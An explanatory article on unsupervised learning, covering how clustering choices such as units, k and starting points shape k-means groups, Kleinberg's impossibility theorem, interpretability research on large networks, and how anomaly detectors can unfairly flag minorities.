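# Unsupervised models that sort data in ways their creators cannot explain, and how to assess them before use

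## What unsupervised models do, and what it means that nobody can explain them

Unsupervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm finds structure in unlabeled data. A label is the correct answer attached to a training example, such as "spam" for an email or "cat" for a photograph. In supervised learning, people supply these labels, and training adjusts a model until its outputs match them. An unsupervised algorithm gets only the emails or photographs and an objective, which is a quantity to minimize or maximize.

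Self-supervised learning is a form of unsupervised learning in which the training task comes from the data itself. For example, a program cuts two crops from one photograph and trains a network to match them, or hides the next word of a sentence and trains a network to predict it. The right answers are already in the data, so nobody has to write them down. Some writers treat self-supervised learning as a separate category between unsupervised and supervised learning.

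Three outputs of these models matter most to an organisation that wants to act on them. A cluster is a set of items that an algorithm groups together because it measures them as similar. A supermarket might cluster its customers by what they buy and send each group different offers. An anomaly score is a number for how unusual an item is compared with the data used to build the model, and a bank can hold a card payment whose score is high. A representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a model produces for an item, so that items it treats as similar have lists that are close together. An online shop that shows "similar items" beneath a lamp may be finding the products whose lists are closest to the lamp's.

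An autoencoder is one way to learn a representation. An encoder f compresses each item x into a shorter list of numbers z = f(x), and a decoder g rebuilds the item from z. Training adjusts both functions until g(f(x)) is close to x. Because z is too short to hold everything about x, training keeps whatever helps most with the rebuilding, and nobody specifies what that should be.

### What a label does besides training the model

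Someone who labels a photograph "cat" has decided that the category is cats, not fur, sofas or indoor lighting. The developer can also set some of the labelled photographs aside, test the model on them and report its error rate.

Without labels, a model's groups have no fixed meaning and there are no correct answers to test them against. Suppose a developer asks a clustering algorithm to sort photographs of cats and dogs into two groups. It may separate cats from dogs, or it may separate indoor pictures from outdoor ones, which is also a valid division. If asked for four groups, it may separate breeds, and that would not make the two-group answer wrong. The algorithm only numbers the groups, and a person names them after looking at their members. The developer cannot calculate an error rate, because nothing in the data counts as a mistake. The developer can report how tightly the groups hold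 together, but that is close to what the algorithm was already optimising.

Self-supervised models are a partial exception. Matching image crops has a right answer, so the developer can measure how often the network finds it. But if a hospital uses the resulting representation to look up "similar patients", that measurement doesn't show whether the patients are alike in a way that matters for treatment.

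Labels are an imperfect check on a model. People mislabel things, and a supervised model can reach the right label through an irrelevant feature, such as a text mark on an X-ray (researchers call this the Clever Hans effect). But with labels, a developer can at least discover that the model got a particular case wrong.

### Three things a creator may be unable to state

The clustering algorithm k-means is simple enough to run on paper. It places k centres so that the summed squared distance from each item to its nearest centre is small. In symbols, for items xᵢ and centres cⱼ, it tries to minimise

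Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²

Suppose a shop describes six customers by visits per month and average spend per visit in pounds: (1, 50), (2, 60), (3, 40), (7, 10), (8, 20) and (9, 15). With k set to 2, the algorithm starts with the customers at (1, 50) and (9, 15) as centres. It assigns every customer to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until no customer changes group. The final centres are (2, 50) and (8, 15). The customer at (3, 40) is in the group that spends more per visit because its squared distance to (2, 50) is 1 + 100 = 101, compared with 25 + 625 = 650 to (8, 15).

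So the shop knows exactly what rule placed this customer, but that doesn't make the rule a good one. The groups depend on settings that the arithmetic doesn't justify, such as having two groups rather than three, or counting a pound as much as a visit. The shop also doesn't know what the group stands for. Customers who come rarely and spend a lot might be families doing one large monthly shop, people who live far away, or café owners buying stock, and the two columns of numbers fit all of these.

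A model's creator may be able to explain some of these things but not others: the rule it follows, why the rule works, and what its categories mean. A fraud detector that scores each payment by its average distance from the five most similar past payments has a rule that a clerk could apply. It is much less clear why distance should indicate fraud, since the first payment of a holiday is also far from the rest, and a thief who buys groceries does not stand out. With a deep network (a model made of many layers of simple computing units), the creator often cannot explain the rule. The photographs that the network places nearest to a picture of a terrier may all show terriers, so the meaning of the group seems obvious. But the network placed the picture there through an enormous number of multiplications, which the creator cannot condense into a reason.

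Anyone who complains that nobody can explain a model should therefore specify which of these is missing. The shop could print out all the arithmetic and still not know who its big spenders are. Even if it found a convincing name for the group, it would still need to check whether the grouping was worth making.

### What creators know

Even when creators cannot explain how a model sorts data, they have its code, objective, training data and parameters, which are all the numbers set by training. For a very large model, they have the data files, but nobody has read them all.

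Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which builds large language models, gives a similar list in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Developers set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the model emerge from these. He compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but not the exact shape. OpenAI, a competitor, describes its own position in much the same way in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025): "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

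Both companies do research on this problem and Amodei's essay argues for more of it, so they have some interest in stressing how much is unknown. But this is awkward for a firm to admit about its own product, and the research literature supports them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of attempts to work out the computations inside networks, says that developers need only design the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms a system has learned. Little had changed by September 2026, when VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that every leading AI lab had a team whose job was to find out what the lab's own models were doing.

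These statements all concern large networks, mostly language models, which companies train first by self-supervision and then by other methods. They do not apply to k-means on a spreadsheet.

### Opacity, and how far it extends

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons a model may be opaque. A company or a state may keep it secret, the person facing it may lack the training to read code or mathematics, or the model may compute at a scale and in a manner that does not match the way people reason, so that even an expert with full access cannot follow it. A court order or a confidential audit can deal with secrecy, and teaching can deal with a lack of training. These remedies don't help a bank's data scientist who can see all the parameters of a network but still cannot say why it placed two customers side by side.

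A system can be complex without being inexplicable. An airline's booking system may run to millions of lines of code, and perhaps no single person understands all of it. But programmers wrote those lines for a purpose, and someone can trace a wrong fare to the line that caused it. An error in a trained network can't be traced to a line of code in this way. Amodei draws the same contrast, noting that a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to.

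Many models are harder to explain than the six-customer example but easier than a large network. With 200 features instead of two, k-means still assigns each item by a sum that anyone can check, but the sum has 200 terms, and an item's group may depend on small contributions from many of them.

OpenAI tried to build networks that are easier to understand. Its researchers trained language models similar in design to GPT-2, an early and fairly small model, but forced the vast majority of the weights (the strengths of the connections between units, or neurons) to be zero. This left each neuron with a few dozen connections instead of thousands. For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers then pruned the model to the smallest part that could still do the task. One task was to end a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The surviving part, or circuit,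 records whether the opening mark was single or double, skips back over the text in between, and copies the type to the end. The circuit worked with the rest of the model removed, and the model failed when the researchers deleted the circuit's few connections. At a fixed size, however, more zeros make a model less capable as well as easier to understand, and large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted even in these small models.

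Nick Cammarata helped establish the pessimistic view of ordinary networks, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) he argues that most of their neurons are readable as they stand and that earlier researchers, himself included, misread the evidence. His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. For years researchers took this as proof that networks pack unrelated things together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour, which would also account for its response to fox faces and V-shaped flames. InceptionV1 learned from labelled images, but none of the labels described what this neuron was for. The model was the same under both readings, and the second is a better candidate for what the neuron's category stands for.

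In 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. His preliminary estimate is now that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, his estimate is near 90%, but there he counts "neuron poles", apparently the positive and negative directions of a neuron taken separately. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating the step from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like gain. The two figures come from different models, count different units and probably use different standards of success. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told the field not to expect much to change. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as saying the work was "not a significant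 update to the big picture". He also said its definition of a single meaning was too loose, and he doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, especially when it acts in combination with others.

Nanda's doubt about combinations matters more than the percentages to someone who has to rely on a representation. A network uses very many neurons at once to place a photograph. Even if most of them can be understood individually, we are still some way from explaining why this photograph landed next to that one, in the way the shop could explain the position of its customer at (3, 40).

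### Whether "automated" means objective

Because nobody labelled the data, the output of an unsupervised model can look like a plain fact about it. Official descriptions sometimes give the same impression. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, includes unsupervised learning among the techniques that build models through "automated discovery of patterns and correlations in data without extensive programming".

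Suppose a clustering algorithm receives only measurements of gene activity and separates the patients who took a drug from those who did not. This is arguably better evidence that the drug affects gene activity than a supervised model that distinguishes the two groups, because the supervised model was trained with labels showing which patients took the drug.

But people make decisions before and after the model sorts the data. Somebody chose the patients and the measurements, and either picked a measure of distance and a number of groups or accepted the software's defaults. Somebody then looked at the result and named it. In hierarchical clustering, which nests small groups inside larger ones in a tree, analysts often decide by eye where to cut the tree. K-means with k set to 3 will normally return three groups whether or not the data contain any. The results also depend on who is in the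 data. Genome databases, for example, draw mostly on people of European ancestry, so a pattern in them may not hold for other people.

Even if people choose everything that matters, the algorithm does more than return their assumptions to them. An analyst's choices may in principle determine the groups in a million records, but she did not know those groups beforehand, and some of them will surprise her. A surprising group isn't necessarily real, but it gives her hypotheses that she would not otherwise have had.

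In practice, the choice of grouping is also limited. Someone can design a distance measure to produce any grouping they like, but the measure will look contrived to anyone who inspects it, and practitioners mostly use a few standard ones. Several plausible groupings usually remain. Reasonable people can disagree about which is best, and they may have to suspend judgement or choose on other grounds, such as simplicity or fit with what they already know.

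Unsupervised results can be checked against other evidence, which weakens the sceptic's objection. Cancer researchers who have clustered tumours into possible subtypes often compare how long the patients in each group survive, using a log-rank test to check whether the survival curves differ by more than chance would produce. If survival played no part in forming the groups, a clear difference is independent support for them, and the lack of one suggests that the algorithm may have fitted noise. Without such a check, the sceptic's objection still mostly applies. For example, an employer who clusters job applicants and rejects everyone in one cluster never finds out how those applicants would have performed.

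## How clustering turns its designer's choices into categories

Before a clustering algorithm sorts anyone, somebody has to make several decisions. Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, lists the main ones: which features (measured variables) to use, whether to put them on a common scale, how to measure dissimilarity, which algorithm to run and how many clusters to ask for. He argues that no algorithm is best for every purpose, so whoever makes these decisions needs to know what the clusters are for. K-means also needs a starting point, which most people leave to the software.

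### How k-means reaches its groups

K-means is designed to minimise the within-cluster sum of squares, which is the sum of the squared distances from each item to its group's centre. In principle, a program could calculate this sum for every possible division and keep the division with the lowest. There are only seven ways to divide four items into two groups, but more than 500 million billion ways to divide sixty items into two. The problem is also NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time.

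Software therefore normally uses Lloyd's algorithm, the shortcut that sorted the shop's six customers. It starts from k centres, often k items picked at random, then alternates between assigning each item to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its group.

Reassigning the items cannot raise the sum of squares, because each item either keeps its centre or switches to a nearer one. Moving the centres cannot raise it either, because each centre moves to its group's mean, which is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the group's members. There are finitely many divisions, so the procedure has to stop. But it only improves on the division it already has, so it may stop at one that is far from the best.

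### Four people, divided by income or by age

Suppose a lender has the ages and incomes of four people. A is 25 and earns 30,000 euros, B is 60 and earns 31,000, C is 26 and earns 50,000, and D is 61 and earns 51,000. The lender asks k-means for two groups. The within-cluster sum of squares for the two plausible divisions depends on the units:

| Units | By income: {A, B} and {C, D} | By age: {A, C} and {B, D} |
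|---|---|---|
| Years and euros | 1,001,225 | 400,000,001 |
| Years and thousands of euros | 1,226 | 401 |
| Standard deviations of each feature | 4.01 | 3.99 |

If income is measured in euros, the best split is by income. A difference of one year then counts as much as a difference of one euro, so the 35 years between A and B matter little compared with the 20,000 euros between A and C. If income is measured in thousands of euros, one year counts as much as 1,000 euros, and the best split is by age. The best split changes from income to age when one year counts as much as about 570 euros.

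The algorithm grouped people by age, although nobody chose age as the category. Somebody included age in the file, and somebody, perhaps a different person, divided the incomes by 1,000 to make the column easier to read. Neither of them decided how many euros of income should count as much as one year of age, but the algorithm has to weigh the two against each other, and the units determine how it does so.

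The starting point can also change the result. If the lender measures income in thousands and the algorithm starts with A and C as its centres, B joins A and D joins C. The centres move to the means of these pairs, but everyone is still nearest to their own centre. The algorithm therefore stops at the income split, where the sum is three times the lowest possible. Analysts usually run k-means from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest sum. That would find the age split here, but the lender would still not know whether thousands of euros was the right unit.

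The usual way to handle differing units is to standardise, which means dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values are spread. This stops a feature with values around 1,000 from outweighing one with values between 0 and 1. For the four people, standardising makes the two splits score almost the same, with the age split ahead by less than half a percent. It also makes one standard deviation of age count as much as one of income, so the relative weight of a year of age and a unit of income changes whenever the people in the file change. Hennig doesn't think standardising is always desirable.

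He prefers to decide first what the clusters should mean, because the features define that meaning. In his study of social strata with Liao, income had to be a feature even if incomes showed no clear groups, because a stratification without income would have been about something else. A lender who wants income groups can make the same argument for giving income more weight, but a result that depends on how someone formatted a spreadsheet is much harder to defend.

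### Trees and dense regions

Hierarchical clustering usually begins with every item in its own group. It repeatedly joins the two closest groups until only one is left, which produces a tree. It needs no starting centres, and the analyst can choose the number of groups afterwards by cutting the tree. But she has to define "closest" for groups with several members. Single linkage uses the distance between the nearest pair of items from the two groups, complete linkage uses the farthest pair, and average linkage uses the average distance over all pairs. All three first join A to C and B to D when income is in thousands of euros, but A to B and C to D when it is in euros.

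The analyst can also supply almost any measure of dissimilarity, and this choice can matter more than the linkage. Suppose a hospital records which of 100 symptoms each patient has, and two patients have three symptoms each, with none in common. The simple matching coefficient counts shared absences as agreement, so the patients agree on 94 symptoms and their dissimilarity is 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Jaccard measure ignores shared absences, so their dissimilarity is 1.

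Even the order of the rows can affect the result. If three items are equally far apart, a program that joins groups two at a time has to pick a pair, and it may take the first one in the file. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method restricted to two-way branches can always be independent of how the items are numbered.

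Density-based methods group items in crowded regions separated by emptier space. In DBSCAN, a common example, the analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of items. An item with at least that many items within the radius, counting itself, is a core item. Core items within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with any other items within the radius of a core item, and the algorithm marks everything else as noise. Suppose the minimum is two and the lender measures income in thousands. A radius of 25 gives the age split, a radius of 36 puts all four people in one cluster, and a radius of 10 marks all four as noise.

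K-means produces compact groups, often of similar size, largely regardless of gaps between them. A density-based cluster, by contrast, can be long and winding, and Hennig points out that a connected dense region may contain items that are very far apart. So two people in the same DBSCAN cluster may have little in common and be linked only by a chain of intermediate people.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

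With so many methods available, it would help to have a few properties that every good one should satisfy. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered three plausible ones and proved that no method can have them all. The theorem covers any rule that takes the distances between items and returns a single division into groups. The properties are:

- **Scale invariance:** if every distance is multiplied by the same positive number, the groups stay the same.
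- **Richness:** for every possible division of the items, there is some set of distances for which the method returns it.
- **Consistency:** if items in the same group move closer together or stay put, and items in different groups move apart or stay put, the groups stay the same.

Suppose a method has all three properties, and apply it to the four people. By richness, some set of distances d₁ leaves each person in a separate group, and another set d₂ puts all four together. Shrink every distance in d₁ by the same factor until each is shorter than the corresponding distance in d₂. By scale invariance, the four people are still separate. Now lengthen the distances until they equal those in d₂. This only moves separate groups apart, so by consistency the four people stay separate. But the method puts all four together when the distances are d₂, which is a contradiction.

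Excluding these two extreme results does not remove the conflict, which arises whenever a method can return both a grouping and a finer version of it. Any two of the properties are compatible, however, and single linkage can satisfy each pair, depending on when it stops joining groups. Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates richness, stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency.

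Scale invariance only covers changes that multiply every distance by the same factor, so it does not protect the lender from a change in one column. K-means with a fixed k is scale invariant, since doubling every distance leaves each item nearest to the same centre. But changing income from euros to thousands of euros shrinks the distance from A to B by a factor of about 29 and the distance from A to C by about 1,000, so A's nearest neighbour changes from B to C.

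In the best-known reply to the theorem, *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), Ackerman and Ben-David argue that the contradiction comes largely from how Kleinberg formulated the problem, and in particular from consistency. They draw six good clusters, then change the distances in a way that consistency permits, so that three clusters fit the data better. The original six may be as good as before, but it seems wrong to require a method to keep returning them.

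Ackerman and Ben-David therefore apply the three properties to a measure that scores groupings. Consistency now requires only that such a change does not worsen a grouping's score, though another grouping may now score better. In this form the properties are compatible. One measure that satisfies them divides each item's distance to its closest centre by its distance to the second closest, then averages the results. Lower values are better. Multiplying all the distances by the same number leaves these ratios unchanged.

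*High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) objects that the 2008 reply places no requirements on the clustering method itself. *Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) makes the related point that the best grouping need not stay the best after its clusters become tighter and farther apart. Both objections are reasonable from someone who has to choose an algorithm, but the 2008 reply does answer people who took the theorem to mean that nobody can define good clustering without contradiction.

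Cohen-Addad and colleagues still study clustering methods, but require consistency only when the natural number of clusters has not changed. Single linkage then satisfies all three properties. K-means does so only under strict conditions. Their proof assumes that every item is more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own, and that the largest cluster is at most one and a half times the size of the smallest. Few customer databases are likely to meet these conditions.

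A clustering method can also avoid Kleinberg's theorem by returning a tree, which can keep an old group while showing new groups inside it. Kuroda and colleagues prove that infinitely many tree methods satisfy versions of all three properties at once. These methods agree on clusters that are well enough separated, but can otherwise produce incompatible trees. A lender who needs to put each person in one group still has to cut the tree, and Kleinberg's theorem then applies again.

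So the theorem rules out one combination of properties in one kind of method. It doesn't show that clusters are never real or that all groupings are equally good. It also has no bearing on whether the lender should measure income in thousands, because it starts from distances that are calculated after someone has chosen the features and units.

### Groups in data that have none

K-means divides data into the number of clusters it is given, even when the data contain no groups. Imagine sixty people, one of each age from 20 to 79. The ages are evenly spaced, but k-means with k set to 2 separates the people under 50 from the rest. The sum of squares falls from 17,995 for a single group to 4,495, a 75% reduction that could be mistaken for evidence of two real groups. With k set to 3, the sum falls to 1,995 and the boundaries move to 40 and 60.

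This happens because every item has a nearest centre, whether or not there is empty space between the centres. Adding another centre lowers the best possible sum unless it is already zero, so the sum cannot show how many groups there are. Many analysts use the "elbow" method, in which they look for the point after which extra clusters bring much less improvement. In the version that Cohen-Addad and colleagues define, the analyst divides the best sum for k − 1 clusters by the best sum for k and chooses the k with the highest ratio. For the sixty ages the ratio is about 4.0 at k = 2 and 2.3 at k = 3, so the analyst would choose two clusters. The definition does not allow an answer of one. There are separate tests for false clusters, but someone has to decide to run them.

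Sometimes it doesn't matter whether the groups are real. A company with three sales teams may want to divide its customers into three sets of similar people, and k-means can do that. *Clustering* (Guyon, von Luxburg and Williamson, 2009) gives the example of compressing a million items into a thousand clusters so that another program can handle them. The clusters could differ on every run without harm, provided the whole system still works. But if the company then claims to have discovered three types of customer, it needs evidence beyond the k-means result.

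### Why the deciding feature becomes hard to name

*Interpretable Clustering* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a lender who clusters applicants by age, gender, income and credit score. The groups may be well separated even when it is unclear which attributes separate them. With only two features, the lender could see from a table that the groups differ by age. Hu, Jiang and colleagues add that the reasoning behind such results can be opaque even to an algorithm's designers. That claim is too strong for k-means, since an analyst can break each squared distance into one term per feature, though the terms may not point to any single feature.

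Overlapping features are one reason. Suppose the lender measures income in thousands, so that the best split is by age, and then adds three columns that track income exactly, such as estimated spending power. Income now counts four times. The sum for the age split rises to 1,601, while the sum for the income split rises only to 1,229, so the groups switch back to income. The switch can't be traced to a single column, because removing any one of the four would make age the best split again.

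Guyon and colleagues note that in data with many features, different subsets of them often support completely different clusterings. A hospital's patients might fall into one set of groups by blood test results and another by how often they visit. An algorithm that uses all the features may return either grouping, or a compromise between them that is hard to describe.

In very noisy data, there may be no deciding feature. In *The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) study data that do contain two groups, but with many features and heavy random noise. They prove that Lloyd's algorithm will almost certainly return the division it started with, whether or not that division is right.

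This happens because each item pulls the mean, or centre, of its own group slightly towards itself. In a group of twenty, an item contributes a twentieth of the centre. Noise therefore adds about 5% less than the noise variance to the item's expected squared distance from its own centre, and about 5% more than the noise variance to its expected squared distance from the centre of another group of twenty. Chance would hide this difference if there were only a few features, but it becomes reliable with enough of them. If the noise is also strong, this difference outweighs the real difference between the groups, and every item stays in the group where the random start put it.

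The information needed to find the groups is still in the data. Hartigan's algorithm, a variant of k-means from 1975, moves one item at a time and corrects for the item's effect on its own centre. Lederman and colleagues prove that it recovers the right groups with high probability when there are enough features. Their proofs assume idealised data with equal noise in every feature, and their proof that Lloyd's algorithm fails also assumes far more features than items. In their simulations, however, Lloyd's algorithm also failed in many settings where the alternatives succeeded.

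Preparing the data adds further choices, some of which look too small to matter. In the study of social strata, Hennig and Liao wanted a doubling of savings from 20,000 to 40,000 dollars to count about as much as one from 2 million to 4 million. Taking logarithms does this, but zero has no logarithm, so they had to add a constant c to everyone's savings first. If c is 1, the distance between having nothing and having 100 dollars is 4.6, while the distance between 100 and 500 dollars is only 1.6. Many algorithms would then put the people without savings in a cluster of their own, whatever their other features. If c is 50, the two distances are 1.1 and 1.3. Hennig and Liao chose 50 because having no savings is not very different in social terms from having a few hundred dollars. With the common default of 1, they might have found a class of people with no savings that was mostly a product of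 the constant.

An analyst often chains several such steps. She might fill in missing values, take logarithms, standardise, and then apply principal component analysis, which replaces the original columns with a smaller number of weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. Hennig warns that this criterion has nothing to do with clustering, so the step may discard what separates the groups. If k-means then divides people by the third weighted sum, the feature that decided the groups is a mixture of every column in the file. She can print the weights, but there may be no ordinary word for what the mixture measures.

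### What a name adds to a cluster

K-means returns numbered groups. Suppose the lender's analyst has expressed the euro amounts in thousands and sees that group 1 contains A and C, who are both young. She believes that young people miss more repayments, so she names the group "high risk". The algorithm grouped A and C only because they are closer to a centre at 25.5 years and 40,000 euros than to one at 60.5 years and 41,000 euros. Neither column contains data on missed repayments.

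If the file had been in euros, she would have seen A and B together, noticed their low incomes and perhaps named that group "high risk" as well. A would have the label in both cases, but B would have it instead of C, even though their finances had not changed.

Biologists have a similar problem when they group specimens by physical traits and call the groups species. They often define a species by interbreeding, which the measurements do not record, so, as Hennig explains, they need outside knowledge to link the groups to species. The lender could check for such a link by comparing the two groups' repayments. Even a real difference would only describe the groups on average. If 8% of one group default and 4% of the other, the first group carries more risk, but 92% of the people labelled "high risk" repay their loans.

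A name can also make a preconception look like a finding. Guyon and colleagues quote Farris, who complained in 1981 that people in biological classification choose the clustering method whose groups agree best with an expert's feelings, and that the expert then claims an "objective" method has proved him right. The analyst would be doing something similar if she tried several settings, kept the one whose groups looked like risk groups to her, and told the lender that she had found them in the data.

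A cluster's name also tends to stay in use after the cluster changes. Suppose the lender's software clusters people using income in euros, and the analyst names the group with A and B "low income". Months later a colleague changes the income column to thousands of euros and runs k-means again. Group 1 now contains A and C, but the lender's screens still show the old name beside it, so C, who earns 50,000 euros, is treated as low income.

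## How anomaly detectors and similarity rankings order people and items

A fraud team with time to check 1,000 claims can't tell from clusters which ones to check first, but if every claim has an anomaly score, the team can start with the most anomalous. A similarity ranking orders items by how close they are to something else. For example, a recruiter might use one to compare résumés with a job advertisement. Because people act on an item's place in the list, a tiny difference in score can determine whom an insurer investigates or an employer interviews.

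### Three ways to measure how unusual an item is

Suppose an insurer has five claims, for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 hundred pounds. One simple score is an item's average distance from its k nearest neighbours, x₁ to xₖ:

s(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖

With k set to 2, the largest claim scores 16.5 because its two nearest neighbours are 16 and 17 away. The claim for 3 scores 1. The result depends on k as well as on the units. If three fraudsters each submit a claim for 20, each of those claims has two neighbours at distance zero and scores 0, the lowest possible.

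Other detectors estimate p(x), which is how densely the data fill the space around an item, and give high scores where the density is low:

s(x) = −log p(x)

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around an item with the density around its neighbours. Houses in a remote valley are far apart, but each is about as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs, so LOF gives them scores near 1, which counts as normal.

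In *Isolation Forest*, Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008) proposed a method that measures how quickly random splits separate an item from the rest, without describing normal items. A program picks a feature at random, picks a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values, and splits the items there. It repeats this within each part, forming a tree, until every item is alone or the tree reaches a height limit. The number of splits on the way to an item is its path length, h(x).

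The five claims have only one feature, so the first cut falls somewhere between 1 and 20. With probability 16/19, or 84%, it falls between 4 and 20 and leaves the largest claim alone at once. Averaged over all possible trees without a height limit, the path length is about 1.2 for the largest claim and 3.4 for the claim for 3. The method turns this average, E[h(x)], into a score between 0 and 1:

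s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

Here c(n), the average path length in a randomly built search tree with n items, is 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n. For five items it is 2.57, so the largest claim scores 0.73 and the claim for 3 scores 0.39. An item with exactly the average path length scores 0.5. Real forests are larger. *IsolationForest* in Weka, a free data-mining package, builds 100 trees by default, each from a sample of 256 items.

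These methods can disagree about how odd an item is. Suppose the claims are for 1, 2, 10, 18 and 19. The middle claim is 8 away from its nearest neighbour, while every other claim is 1 away from its own, so a nearest-neighbour score with k set to 1 clearly picks out the middle claim. Isolation forest separates items with random cuts. One cut can isolate the smallest or largest claim, but the middle claim needs at least two, so its isolation score is only slightly higher than the smallest claim's (0.55 against 0.52). *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) finds more generally that isolation forest is less sensitive than nearest-neighbour methods to anomalies in the centre of the data.

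Pelletier (2024) wrote in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* that these properties were still little understood sixteen years after the method appeared. Pelletier proves that the method is effective at finding geometrically isolated points, but fraudulent claims may not be isolated in this way.

### What the score leaves out

An anomaly score doesn't show what makes an item unusual. One insurance claim may score highly because of its size, another because someone filed it at four in the morning, and a third because several slightly unusual features add up. Distance from the average also doesn't show direction, so a customer who has paid premiums for forty years without claiming may be as far from the average as one who claims every spring.

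Nor does the score say whether being unusual matters. To rank claims by suspicion, the insurer would want to know how common a pattern x is among fraudulent claims compared with honest ones:

p(x | fraud) / p(x | honest)

Without labels, an insurer can estimate only p(x), how common a claim x is among all claims. Ranking claims by −log p(x) gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio p(x | fraud) / p(x) if p(x | fraud) is the same for every x. An insurer that ranks claims this way is acting as if a fraudulent claim were equally likely to look like anything. That may be a tolerable guess when the insurer knows nothing about fraud, but a fraudster who knows about the detector has good reason to make a claim look ordinary.

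If a detector treats features as independent, its score is a sum with one term per feature. A trait that 5% of claimants have, such as needing an interpreter, then adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the scores of the people who have it, and −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to everyone else's. But if fraud is equally common in both groups, the trait should not raise or lower suspicion of anyone, because the ratio above is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

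Now suppose that 10% of claims come with an altered invoice, which is a real sign of fraud and adds 2.3 to the score. On these two features, an honest claimant who needs an interpreter and has a normal invoice scores 3.1. A claimant who needs no interpreter but has an altered invoice scores 2.4, so the detector ranks the honest claimant first.

Deleting the interpreter column may not help, because other columns can carry the same information. If country of birth and preferred language both follow the trait exactly, each adds 3.0. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020), in *FairOD*, describe the general problem as confusing statistical minorities, which detectors look for, with societal minorities, who are also few in number. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) warns of a similar problem at the other end of the scale, where "mainstream" behaviour tends to mean the behaviour of majority groups.

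Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, withheld sensitive attributes such as age and income from World Values Survey answers and a set of census records. They fitted a self-organising map, a grid of reference points arranged so that neighbouring points are alike, to the remaining data. They then measured each person's distance from the nearest reference point, which is a kind of anomaly score. In the strongest case, the rank correlation between this distance and the withheld attribute was 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order.

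When two groups are the same size and group membership has a Pearson correlation of r with a score, the group averages are 2r standard deviations apart, so a correlation of 0.8 means a gap of 1.6. But 0.85 is the best of several results in a preprint by Bingham and colleagues, who promote this map as an auditing tool. The other methods they tried, including autoencoders, reached 0.44 at most.

A modest difference between groups can become very large at the top of the list. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) examines a rule that flags people who match at least a certain number of attributes. In census data, Asian-Pacific Islander men matched 3.68 attributes on average and Black women 1.49. The rule flagged the men 4.1 times as often as the women at a threshold of three matches, 30 times as often at six, and 107 times as often at seven, though the group sizes imply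 that only one woman was flagged at seven. The rule counts matches rather than estimating rarity, but an anomaly detector can widen gaps in the same way if its users investigate only the highest scores.

### Tests and repairs for unfair flagging

*A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection* (Davidson and Ravi, 2020) shows why checking one protected trait at a time is not enough. In its example, a detector flags two married men and two unmarried women but does not flag two unmarried men and two married women. Half of each group are women and half are married, so the detector looks fair on each trait alone. But the description "male or unmarried" fits all four flagged people and only two of the four unflagged people.

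Their test searches for descriptions of this kind. Someone first sets a limit on how many unflagged people a description can fit and still count as evidence of unfairness. If the search finds a description within that limit, the output counts as unfair. Davidson and Ravi ran five standard detectors on census data, with 36 values for education, marital status, family relationship, race and sex, and concluded that all five were unfair. Their scores ranged from 0.41 for a distance-based detector to 0.63 for a graph-based one, with higher scores being fairer.

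The test needs data on the protected traits, which many organisations don't hold. It also can't distinguish a trait that is merely rare from one that is associated with the behaviour the detector is meant to find. Davidson and Ravi accept that a person has to judge whether a description the search finds shows real unfairness.

Shekhar and colleagues tried to repair the detector itself. Their starting point is an autoencoder, which scores an item by how badly it rebuilds it, ‖x − g(f(x))‖². Rare kinds of item contribute little to the total error in training, so the network learns to rebuild them less well. FairOD, their modified version, minimises a sum of three quantities:

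- the ordinary rebuilding error
- the correlation between people's scores and their membership of a protected group
- a penalty for changing the order of people within each group, especially near the top

The third is included because flagging people at random would easily produce equal flag rates. FairOD uses group membership during training but doesn't need it to score a new person. A simpler repair would flag the same percentage from the top of each group's list. That makes the rates exactly equal, but the organisation has to treat people differently according to their group, which Shekhar and colleagues say is unlawful in some settings.

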